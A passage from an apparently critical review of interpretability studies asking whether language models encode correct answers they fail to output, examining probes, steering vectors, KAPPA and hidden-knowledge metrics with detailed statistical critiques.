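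Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from one system and 1.2% of those from the other, so sorting the images by system alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on both scored 0.931 on the pooled images, but only 0.805 and 0.733 on the two systems separately. Another network correctly identified which system an image came from more than 99.9% of the time.

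In the triage data, however, the probe does detect something about hazards beyond the source of the text, at least in the physician's texts. Pairing each hazard with each harmless text gives 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs, and the physician wrote both texts in 8,976 of them. An AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe puts about 680 pairs in the wrong order. Even if all of these were among the 8,976, the probe would still order 92% of the physician-written pairs correctly. For pairs of real messages, the same reasoning guarantees only 70%. Both percentages are approximate if Basu and colleagues averaged the AUROC over separate test sets.

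The probe may be detecting little more than vocabulary. Its AUROC is already 0.964 at layer 0, and the lowest value at any layer is 0.954, at layer 3. Averaged hidden states that early in the network contain little beyond which words occur in the text, and a word like "overdose" is informative on its own. In each round of testing, the probe also learned from about 320 labelled texts which patterns go with a hazard, while Qwen had no labelled examples. A classifier trained only on word counts would be a useful baseline. If its AUROC were also 0.96, the words in the texts could explain the probe's success, which would then be weak evidence that Qwen had identified the hazards.

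### Four attempts at correction

Basu and colleagues tried to correct the missed hazards in four ways. The first used another model, Steerling-8B, in which part of the computation passes through 33,732 named concepts that a user can overwrite. The second used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of learned features, only a few of which should be active at a time. The last two added a vector to Qwen's hidden state at the last token. As controls, they changed random concepts or features, or added a random vector.

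| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost | Random control: corrected | Random control: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Steerling: concepts set to high values from detected hazards | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | – | – |
| Qwen: autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: vector at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | – | – |
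| Qwen: vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | – | – |
| Qwen: vector at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | – | – |

The Steerling results look like noise. Steerling detected 36% of the hazards in the physician's texts. If every reply were redrawn with a 36% chance of detection regardless of the text, about 30 missed hazards would become detected and about 30 detected ones would become missed. The random control produced similar counts, 26 and 29. Basu and colleagues also did not train a probe on Steerling, so they had no evidence that it held unused knowledge.

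The autoencoder result is suspicious for a different reason. Basu and colleagues set 20 features at layer 14 to their average value when Qwen detected a hazard, then to twice that average, and then changed random features instead. None of these edits changed any output. They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. But a random push of strength 1 at layer 23 changed 14 of 144 outcomes. Passing a state through an imperfect autoencoder should also disturb the model somewhat, no matter which features are changed. A simpler explanation is that the edit never took effect, perhaps because of a fault in the code.

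A positive control could settle this. If zeroing the whole state at layer 14 also left every reply unchanged, the edit would not be reaching the model. Basu and colleagues report no such check, so their result is not evidence against steering with features. Their autoencoder was also weak. They trained its 16,384 features on 62,662 token states, fewer than four per feature, and on average 1,455 features were active at once.

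The last two methods are nearly the same, although Basu and colleagues call one activation patching and the other a truthfulness separator vector. Both take the average state for detected hazards, subtract the average for missed ones, scale the difference to length 1 and add a multiple of it. At strength 1, neither changed more outcomes than a random vector did. Some of those changes may not come from steering, because Qwen's original replies were sampled randomly from its probabilities, while the steered replies always used the most likely next token. An unsteered run that also used the most likely token would show how many outcomes change without steering.

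At higher strengths the direction does seem to matter. With strength 5 at layer 23, the vector corrected 10 more hazards than it lost, while a random vector lost 6 more than it corrected (9 versus 3). Strength 10 gave the best result, with 19 corrections and 4 losses, but the experimenters ran out of computing time before finishing its random control. They also don't report how many harmless texts the steered model flagged, so steering may have made it flag all texts more often, hazardous or not.

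None of this tests whether Qwen detected the 60 hazards that stayed uncorrected, because the steering didn't use the probe's output. The steering vector was the same for every text, and its cosine similarity with the direction that separates hazards from harmless texts was only 0.50. The probe used an average over all tokens, while the steering changed only the last one. About half of the "missed" hazards had a suitable reply in other words, so the vector partly captures phrasing. Some corrections may only be a change from "the patient's provider" to "your provider". This problem remains even if the phrase list affects steered and unsteered replies equally, as Basu and colleagues argue.

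Because they counted only hazards, pushing the model towards detection always pushed it towards the known right answer. The result therefore resembles a gold-target control, and 24% is low for one, not far above the 18% for DeepSeek-Coder in the binding experiments. It shows that this vector has little control over the reply at the strengths they tried, which could be true whatever information Qwen held about the hazards.

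Researchers can also look for such a gap in the text a model writes, without a probe. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that in 3.1 to 9.1% of questions about cancer treatment, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the right next step but the final decision did not follow it. A model can mention a step without concluding that it is right, so even these figures may overstate the gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest rate, but it also committed to an action more readily than other models, often the wrong one. As with the alarm threshold in triage, the size of the gap depends on how readily a model commits to an action.

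### Writing the probe's reading into the prediction

Park and colleagues used the probe's reading directly. They trained two linear probes on the state at the last token of a multiple-choice question. The knowledge probe predicts the right option, and the prediction probe predicts the option that the model will choose, right or wrong. Each produces one score per option. Their method, KAPPA, finds the smallest change to the hidden state h after which the prediction probe gives the scores that the knowledge probe gave before the change:

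h′ = h + W_pred (W_predᵀ W_pred)⁻¹ (W_knowᵀ h + b_know − W_predᵀ h − b_pred).

The last bracket is the difference between the two sets of scores, and the matrices in front of it convert that difference into the shortest vector that removes it. In the experiments, Park and colleagues aimed for 30 times the knowledge scores at a single layer, or 10 times at each of several layers, so the changes were larger than the formula implies.

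In the two-coordinate example from the first section, coordinate one determines the answer and coordinate two encodes the manual's figure. The prediction probe reads coordinate one and the knowledge probe reads coordinate two. For an 18-month manual, KAPPA changes the state from (−0.5, +1) to (+1, +1), and the answer becomes "18". For a 12-month manual, it gives (−1, −1), and the answer stays "12". KAPPA produces the right answer in both cases, although the network never uses coordinate two. A gain from KAPPA shows that the right answer is decodable and that the output is steerable, but not that a mechanism in the network for using the information had failed.

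The table shows accuracy in percent when KAPPA acts on three layers. The benchmarks cover grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), hard reasoning tasks (BBH), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), social stereotypes (BBQ), and exam questions (MMLU).

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | With KAPPA | Knowledge probe | Llama-3.1-8B | With KAPPA | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.8 | 49.1 | 50.3 | 32.6 | 34.6 | 36.6 |
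| BBH, algorithmic | 51.0 | 52.2 | 55.4 | 45.1 | 49.2 | 50.7 |
| BBH, language | 61.1 | 62.8 | 66.2 | 59.6 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 58.8 | 61.9 | 80.1 | 56.7 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| BBQ, age | 83.2 | 83.9 | 92.5 | 59.9 | 72.3 | 89.1 |
| BBQ, religion | 79.6 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 67.6 | 76.5 | 78.1 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 78.8 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 74.0 | 73.2 | 73.4 |
| MMLU, science and maths | 65.2 | 65.5 | 65.4 | 54.7 | 54.0 | 54.9 |

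On TruthfulQA, KAPPA closes 86% of the gap between Llama's answers and the probe's, but only 15% of the gap for Qwen. It raises the share of questions on which Qwen's output matches the probe only from 61.8% to 65.1%, so the writing step is the weak point in Qwen. In the binding experiments, steering Qwen towards the known right answer also left almost half of the errors uncorrected. Using the same steering vector for every question raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA only to 62.3%, so adapting the steering to each question helps a good deal.

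KAPPA also follows the probe when the probe is less accurate than the model. Qwen3-14B answers 63.5% of the maths questions correctly, and its knowledge probe only 56.6%. Applying KAPPA to one layer lowered the model's accuracy to 53.0%.

The maths questions also show the difference between an answer the model has computed but not used and one it has not yet computed. Qwen2.5-7B gets 47.8% right when it must choose an option at once, but 91.6% when it can answer freely and write out its steps. The probe reaches 50.3% on the multiple-choice version. For most of the questions that Qwen gets wrong only when it answers at once, the right option probably isn't in the hidden state yet, so a correction can't bring it into the output.

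### What the knowledge probe learns

On exam questions, the knowledge probe mostly repeats the model's own answer. On MMLU's science and maths questions, it agrees with Qwen 89.7% of the time, although Qwen gets 34.8% of them wrong. Since the two disagree on only 10.3% of the questions and the probe's accuracy is just 0.2 points higher, the probe can be right where Qwen is wrong on at most 5.3% of the questions, or 15% of Qwen's errors. Guessing among the other three options would be right on 33% of those errors. The accuracy gap is therefore small because the probe can hardly find a right answer that Qwen misses.

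On TruthfulQA, by contrast, the same calculation shows that the probe picks the right option on 52 to 72% of Qwen's errors. Qwen may represent the truth but output a popular misconception, or the probe may have learned from its 2,208 labelled prompts what a right answer on TruthfulQA looks like. *Judging by the cover* reports that 25% of the benchmark's true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. *New improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, by the benchmark's creators, explains that several wrong options may be paraphrases of each other, so avoiding them can give a score much better than chance.

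The creators doubt that models exploit this, since nearly all of them score higher when they are given only one wrong option. But a probe trained on labels may well exploit it, and if the model does not use the same cue, the result would be the kind of gap that Park and colleagues found. One could test this by hiding the question and showing the model only the options. If the probe still scored near 80%, its accuracy would not depend on the model knowing the answer.

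Labels can also teach a probe to guess differently from the model. BBQ describes two people, such as a younger and an older one, and asks which of them fits a stereotype. Often the text doesn't say, so the right answer is "undetermined". Park and colleagues report that Qwen chose this option in 13 to 27% of cases and the probe in 38 to 51%. (The accuracies they give alongside these figures match Llama's results, not Qwen's.) They suggest that the model's preference for definite answers overrides its knowledge. But the probe may just have learned how often "undetermined" is right, and a user could also put that information in the prompt.

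If the probes detected a general signal for the right answer, a probe trained on one test should work on others. Park and colleagues found little transfer, most of it between similar tests. For example, using the TruthfulQA probes on BBQ's age questions raised agreement by 5.7 points. This pattern is consistent with probes learning something specific to each test, though related tests could also share a real signal.

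In their ICML 2026 slides, Park and colleagues report that the knowledge and prediction directions are nearly perpendicular in late layers, and that across eight tests the gap is larger where the directions are further apart (a rank correlation of 0.976). They call this separation the structural driver of the gap. However, random directions in a space this large are also nearly perpendicular, at about 88.7 degrees. The correlation may also be close to automatic, because the two probes train on almost the same labels when a model usually answers correctly, and both the labels and the learned directions differ more when it often answers wrongly.

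### Causal questions that contradict common sense

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, report an even larger gap on questions from CLadder, a benchmark of causal reasoning. Some of its stories contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 questions about such stories, models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters gave the right yes/no answer only 35 to 53% of the time, while linear probes on the last token's state scored at least 97%. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the answer the evidence supports but revert to common sense in their output.

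A model that always reverted to common sense would score zero on these questions, because the commonsense answer is always wrong. Scores near 50% suggest instead that the yes/no answers have little to do with the story. Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B said "yes" every time. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 50.0% of the questions that contradict common sense and on only 53.7% of those that agree with it.

The probe and the model also probably answered different questions. Ding and Zhang wrote each question in two directions, "does A cause B" and "does B cause A", and trained the probe to tell them apart. A probe score such as 0.994 is possible with 160 prompts (159 correct) but not with 80, so they apparently scored the probe on both directions and the model's answers on only one. A probe could succeed by recognising the order in which the question names A and B, without any information about whether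 the claim is true. In Qwen2.5-7B, probe accuracy on the commonsense stories was already 98.8% at layer 4, which is early for causal reasoning but not for word order. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their label is partly confounded with the question's format.

Their controls do not rule out this shortcut. In one control task, they gave each cause-effect pair a random label, and the probes scored only 64 to 69%. But both directions of a question shared that label, so recognising the direction would not have helped. In another test, they trained probes on one phrasing and tested them on four others. Average accuracy fell to 67%, and some combinations were at chance.

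Ding and Zhang base their main claim on a stricter set of questions, which separate a direct cause from a common cause and from mere correlation. Qwen2.5-14B and its probe both got all of these questions right, so there was no gap between them to explain. When Ding and Zhang left two of the six question types out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one of those types fell to 8.3%. The model still answered every question correctly, so its output was a better guide than the probe to what it had worked out.

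They also intervened on the state after the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Erasing the direction that distinguishes a question from its reverse removed 96% of the difference between the model's output probabilities for the two, while erasing a random direction removed none. The model therefore uses this direction to tell the questions apart. But moving the state along it changed the accuracy of the yes/no answers by at most 2.5 points. The targets for these moves were based on averages over many questions, not on the right answer to each question, so there was little reason to expect a correction.

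Replacing the whole state with one from a commonsense question that the model had answered correctly (the donor) corrected 24 of 42 errors, compared with 13 for a random donor. The model computes its output directly from the state after the last layer, so the patched run gives the donor's answer. The 24 corrections are the cases where that answer was also right for the question the model had missed. They are evidence that the state can cause a right answer, as Ding and Zhang argue, but not evidence of what the model had represented when it answered wrongly.

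The most promising evidence that these models can work out causal direction comes from their own answers. Qwen2.5-7B was 99% accurate when choosing between option A, "A causes B", and option B, "B causes A", compared with 26% on a plain yes/no question. However, as Ding and Zhang describe the test, the right option was always A, so a preference for the first option would give the same result. Qwen doesn't prefer A in every format, since it chose A less than 40% of the time when the options were "yes" and "no". Repeating each question with the options swapped would show whether it had worked out the direction.

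## Facts stored in the weights: hidden knowledge and failed correction

When a model has to answer from memory, the only evidence is what training left in its weights, and locating that evidence means recalling it. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, describe recall in three steps, following earlier work. Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the early layers add information about Obama to the hidden states at his name. Attention in the middle layers carries some of this information to the last token, and the late layers extract the city. If "Honolulu" never gets that far, the model has failed to locate the fact. In a use failure, "Honolulu" gets there but loses to another city, perhaps "Chicago", which often appears near Obama's name in training text. (If a picture shows the person instead, the model must recognise him first.)

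*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) reports that models encode many facts they don't express, and calls this hidden knowledge. Some of these facts hardly ever appear, even when the model answers the question a thousand times. But the method gives the model the right answer and tests whether a probe can tell it from wrong ones, which is closer to recognising an answer than to recalling it.

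### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

For each question, Gekhman and colleagues collect a set of right answers A, which are different phrasings of the same fact, and a set of plausible wrong answers W. A scorer S gives every answer a number. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that scorer, is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

K = (number of pairs with S(right) > S(wrong)) / (|A| · |W|).

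This is nearly an AUROC for a single question, except that ties count as zero. Three of their scorers are external, meaning they use only the model's output probabilities: the probability of the answer's text, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model labels the answer correct when prompted. The internal scorer is a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has processed the question and answer. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if the internal scorer's average K is clearly higher than that of every external scorer.

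One of the questions is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine with the same name. The table shows how the scorers rate six candidate answers for Gemma-2-9B.

| Candidate | Right? | Probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
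| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight right-wrong pairs. By probability, "Volvo" outscores every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" outscores none, so K is 3/8. With P(True), "Volvo Buses" outscores three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" outscores two, so K is 5/8. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, so K is 1.

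However, K does not measure how far apart the scores are. The probe gives "Volvo" a 0.080 probability of being correct, only slightly above the 0.065 it gives "BMW Group". With the usual threshold of 0.5, it would reject all six candidates.

### A thousand answers per question

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on about 1,700 questions each. The questions were about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because these are hard to guess and have one clear answer. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer (the one it gives when it always picks the most likely next token) and sampled 1,000 more. Another language model judged which answers were right. For 64% of the questions, the reference answer was not among the samples, so the researchers added it.

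They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each with one right and one wrong answer. No test fact appeared in this training set. As a check, they also trained classifiers on word counts and on averaged word embeddings, the kind of baseline that the triage study by Basu and colleagues lacked. These classifiers scored about 50% on a balanced test set, which is chance, while a linear classifier on hidden states scored 64%. The hidden states therefore contain some information about correctness beyond what is in the words alone, although 64% is not a high score.

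The probe's average K was higher than the best external scorer's for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama, or 40% overall. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B and 200 samples per question, the gap was 12.5%.

The best external scorer was always P(True), so the 40% compares the probe with the model's rating of a proposed answer, not with the answers it would give unprompted. Gekhman and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because a better internal scorer may exist. But a better external scorer may exist too, and their definition requires the internal scorer to outperform every external one. Only the probe was trained on labelled examples, 4,000 of them, so fine-tuning the model to judge answers on the same examples would make the comparison fairer.

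### Right answers that almost never appear

In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. Yet in 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the added reference answer above every wrong answer although the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2% under a stricter rule that also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 0.01. Gekhman and colleagues describe these as facts that the model knows perfectly but fails to generate. (Never sampled does not mean impossible, since 1,000 samples will miss an answer with a probability of 0.001 in 37% of cases.)

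Some of these successes could be luck. If a question has one right candidate and five wrong ones, random scoring ranks the right one first 17% of the time. The Volvo question has only six candidates. Luck should rarely matter for the spouse questions, which apparently have over 200 different answers each. Breaking down the 9% by number of candidates would show how much of it exceeds chance.

The probe's training data could also have taught it a shortcut. The right answers in that data matched the reference name, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. The probe could have learned to prefer names that look like database entries, and the added reference answer always comes from a database. The classifiers based on words and embeddings would probably have detected a crude difference, but perhaps not a subtle one. A simple control would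 be to add a wrong name from the same database and count how often the probe ranks it first. A preference for likely answers can't explain the result. The right answers in training were ones the model readily gives, so a probe that had learned to favour those would rank a never-sampled answer low.

Even if the 9% holds up, it doesn't support the knows-but-misreports diagnosis, because the probe reads a state that the model computes after processing "Volvo Buses". The name may help the model retrieve a link it couldn't retrieve from the question alone, much as people recognise a name they couldn't recall. Gekhman and colleagues make this comparison when they mention the tip-of-the-tongue state. In that case, the fact is in the weights, but the model failed to locate it when it answered. In a use failure, the right answer would already be in the state just before the model begins its wrong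 answer, and the probe never reads that state.

### Choosing among sampled answers

In an earlier study, *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer is right, and had a probe choose the answer. The probes worked best on the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, a probe at those tokens had an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.75 for the best measure based on output probabilities. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the figures were 0.83 and 0.79.

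Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and kept the one that the probe rated highest. This improved accuracy on all three tasks they tried (trivia, maths and resolving pronouns). The gain reached 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions, such as those where the model usually repeats one wrong answer but gives the right one at least once. They conclude that a model may encode the right answer yet consistently generate a wrong one.

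Those large gains come from groups in which the usual answer is almost certain to be wrong. If the model repeats one wrong answer at least half of the time, choosing the most frequent answer scores close to zero by definition, and a probe that picks the right one on 35 of 100 such questions gains 35 points. (They also report such gains for questions where no sample was right. That can't be correct, since the probe only chooses among the samples, so they probably mean the neighbouring group.)

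Gekhman and colleagues repeated the procedure with 1,000 samples and reported accuracy over all questions, averaged over the three models:

| Method of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sample | 22.0% |
| Sample with the highest probability | 22.3% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Probe, with the reference answer added | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

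The probe beats answer probability by only 1.4 points, a small practical gain next to a 40% gap in K. When the samples contained a right answer, the probe picked one in just over half of the cases. The gain is small partly because K depends on the whole ranking, while the answer picked depends only on the top position. If a scorer ranks five answers in the order right, wrong, wrong, wrong, right, its K is 3/6 and its top choice is right. The order wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong has a higher K, 4/6, but the top choice is wrong.

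For multiple-choice questions, a weak external baseline can exaggerate hidden knowledge. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) scored each option by projecting its hidden state onto a direction estimated from 50 labelled questions. This beat choosing the option with the most probable text by up to 32 points on science and exam questions. But the probability of an option's text also depends on its length and wording, so it is a poor measure of which option the model would choose. A fairer baseline would be the letter the model picks when it sees all the options. By October 2026 the paper had a new title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so Armstrong and colleagues seem to have become more sceptical.

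### What lies behind the disagreements

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) asked in *Cognitive Dissonance* how a probe can be more accurate than the model it reads. They compared the answers of two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with those of linear probes on the final layer. They tested both on yes/no questions from web searches (BoolQ), two-option science exam questions (SciQ), and true or false statements (CREAK).

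| Model | Dataset | Model's answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | SciQ | 76.1% | 78.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | CREAK | 51.1% | 63.5% |
| GPT-J | BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| GPT-J | SciQ | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| GPT-J | CREAK | 50.4% | 71.0% |

They sorted the disagreements between the model and the probe by how confident each was. In confabulation, the model confidently gives a wrong answer while the probe is unsure. In "deception", a term they adopt from earlier work without implying intent, the model is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right. In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the model on others. Only "deception" resembles the diagnosis that a model knows the answer but misreports it, and it was rare on BoolQ and SciQ.

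Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Suppose the model answers "yes" to 100 yes/no questions with 90% confidence, and the probe gives "no" a probability of 55% on each. If the probe is well calibrated, "no" is right on about 55 of them. The probe is then about 10 points more accurate than the model, even though it isn't sure of any answer.

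"Deception" was common only on CREAK, where the models' answers were at chance. If a model's confident answers are unrelated to whether a statement is true, they will contradict about half of the probe's confident and correct predictions. The cause may be a poor prompt, and Liu and colleagues think better prompts probably exist, especially for CREAK.

Averaging the model's and the probe's probabilities was more accurate than using the probe alone in four of the six cases. With GPT-J on SciQ, it raised accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5%, so the model's output contained information that the probe had missed. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct answers. The fine-tuned model's output was more accurate than the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but 1.7 points less accurate on BoolQ. Some of the usual gap between probes and outputs therefore comes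 from giving labelled examples only to the probe.

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that linear models trained on a language model's hidden states, with a few dozen labelled examples, often estimate economic statistics better than the language model's text output does. Here too, the linear models might be reading a stored figure or inferring one from related information, such as a region's wealth. They could also beat the text output on a statistic for which they had no labels. This makes it less likely that their advantage comes merely from the labels, but they could still be either reading the figure or inferring it.

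### Detecting an error without holding the answer

A probe can flag wrong answers without having access to the right ones. Cheang and colleagues explain why by dividing errors into two groups. A model asked where Obama was born may answer "Chicago" because it strongly associates him with that city. They call this an associated hallucination. If the question is about an obscure person, the model may have nothing to recall and produce a common city such as "Portland", which they call an unassociated hallucination.

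To sort the errors, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. An error counted as an associated hallucination if the change exceeded the average for right answers, and as an unassociated one otherwise. On 12,293 questions, Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. They then tested how well several signals distinguish right answers from each kind of error.

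| Signal (Llama-3-8B) | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probe works best when the model has nothing to recall, which is the opposite of knowing but misreporting. Page views do nearly as well on these errors, although they contain no information about where anyone was born. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, and not whether the answer is true. (The sorting rule builds in some of this pattern, because it selects associated errors for their reliance on the subject. Page views and answer probabilities play no part in the rule, however, and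 they show the same pattern.)

They also trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to one kind of error while still answering the ones it got right. When they trained it on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new ones. It also refused associated errors (28%) about as often as questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%). When they trained it on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new ones.

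This criticism applies to the error detectors of Orgad and colleagues more than to K. All candidate answers to a question share the same subject, so a signal about how well the model recalls that subject can't rank them. Gekhman and colleagues chose to compare answers within a question partly for this reason, noting that a model can know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. Orgad and colleagues also compare answers to the same question when they select among samples. But a detector trained on one task rarely did better on another than output probabilities alone, unless both tasks required similar skills.

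Two studies from late 2026 measured how much hidden states add to simpler signals. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 points over prompt features such as the question's category, and were 2.5 points worse for obscure subjects. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding hidden states to a detector that used only the output raised its AUROC by 0.029 and 0.060 on multiple-choice questions. The gain was 0.004 or less on a task where the output-based detector was already close to perfect.

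### Steering along an error direction

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested whether the direction that detects errors can also correct them. They gave 500 trivia questions to each of seven models, from GPT-2 Small with 117 million parameters to Qwen2.5-7B, and trained probes to predict which answers would be wrong. The best probes had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. In the five largest models, the probability the model gave its own answer was a better predictor. The gap was largest for Pythia-6.9B, but its size is unclear because the abstract gives 0.157 and the results table gives 0.101.

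This seems to contradict Orgad and colleagues, whose probes beat output probabilities, but the two teams probed different tokens. Roy and colleagues probed the state just before the answer and the states of the answer's first four tokens. When Orgad and colleagues probed the end of the question, they got 0.76 for Mistral and 0.77 for Llama, about the same as the best output-based measures. Their probes clearly beat those measures only at the tokens that state the answer.

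To test correction, Roy and colleagues computed the difference between the average states for right and wrong answers. They added this direction to the state just before the answer, at one layer and at six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations. This corrected none of the errors in any model. They conclude that practitioners can't rely on such steering to control hallucinations, but leave open whether it failed because the direction has no causal role or because the intervention was badly tuned.

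This result is weak evidence against hidden knowledge. The direction separates questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong, so it indicates that an answer will be wrong but not which answer is right. A question about a bus needs a push towards "Volvo Buses" and a question about a novel needs a push towards its author, but both get the same vector. The vector could correct both answers only if each right answer were already in the state and the vector made later layers use it. If Cheang and colleagues are correct, moving towards the average right answer mostly means moving towards a state of confident recall, which could make a model more certain of "Chicago". In the binding experiments, by contrast, Ravulapalli and colleagues chose a direction for each question that pointed to a particular word.

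The intervention may also have failed for technical reasons. The accuracies imply about 2,400 errors across the seven models, which gives more than 14,000 steered answers, and none was right. Roy and colleagues report the same zero when they sampled the answers randomly instead of always taking the most likely token. Random sampling should have turned a few errors into right answers even if the steering did nothing, as the samples of Gekhman and colleagues show. An exact zero therefore suggests a fault in the edit or the scoring. The study has no gold-target or other positive control to rule this out.

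### The earlier success with TruthfulQA

Steering with a single fixed direction had worked better in Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They trained a probe on the output of every attention head in LLaMA-7B to tell true from false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions. The best head's probe was 83.3% accurate. They then selected the heads with the best probes (48 in the main setting) and, at every token of the answer, shifted each head's output by

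α σ θ,

where θ is the direction from the average false answer to the average true one, σ is the spread of the head's outputs along it, and α sets the strength.

This raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 30.5% to 42.3%, while a random direction raised it only to 31.2%. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the share doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%. Li and colleagues see this as a way to close the gap between "knowing" and "telling". They measure the gap as the probe's accuracy at judging answers minus the model's accuracy at writing them. These are different tasks, and guessing gets half of the judgments right.

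One direction can also improve TruthfulQA results without pointing to any particular answer, because the false answers are mostly popular claims and it is often enough to stop repeating them. Even "I have no comment" counts as true, so the main score also requires answers to be informative. In Vicuna, another LLaMA variant, the share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%, which implies that informativeness fell from about 93% to 84%. On the multiple-choice version of the test, where LLaMA has to rank a true answer above the false ones, accuracy rose only from 25.7% to 28.8%. We would expect a larger gain there if the intervention had mainly released stored facts.

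The directions also helped slightly on other tests. When LLaMA had to choose between the right answer to a trivia question and a plausible false one, accuracy rose from 89.6% to 91.1%. Accuracy also rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions from web searches and from 35.7% to 40.2% on exam questions. Putting the same small set of labelled TruthfulQA questions into the prompt gave a higher combined score (49.5%) than using them to find the directions (43.5%), and doing both gave 51.4%.

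### More computation before the answer

Several studies from 2026 recover facts without accessing hidden states, by letting the model write before it answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia, using only their behaviour to separate facts a model has encoded from those it can recall directly. It found that the best models encode nearly all the facts and mainly fail at recall. Writing out reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

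Reasoning helps models answer questions like "Who is X married to?" even though these have no intermediate steps, and *Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two reasons. The extra tokens give the model room for more computation whatever they contain, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. Both effects fit a failure to find the fact better than a failure to use it. If the right answer had already reached the last token and lost to a competing answer, there would be less reason to expect extra tokens to help, though they could give a weak answer more chances to win. The gains also depend on how the model reasons. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), telling GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step improved recall by only 1.1 and 1.3 points on two question sets, and further training helped models search their memory better.

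Training can also make direct recall more reliable. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward models for right answers they sampled only occasionally, and the models then gave those answers more consistently. This works only if the model sometimes samples the right answer, so it would probably miss many of the facts that never appeared in Gekhman and colleagues' 1,000 samples.

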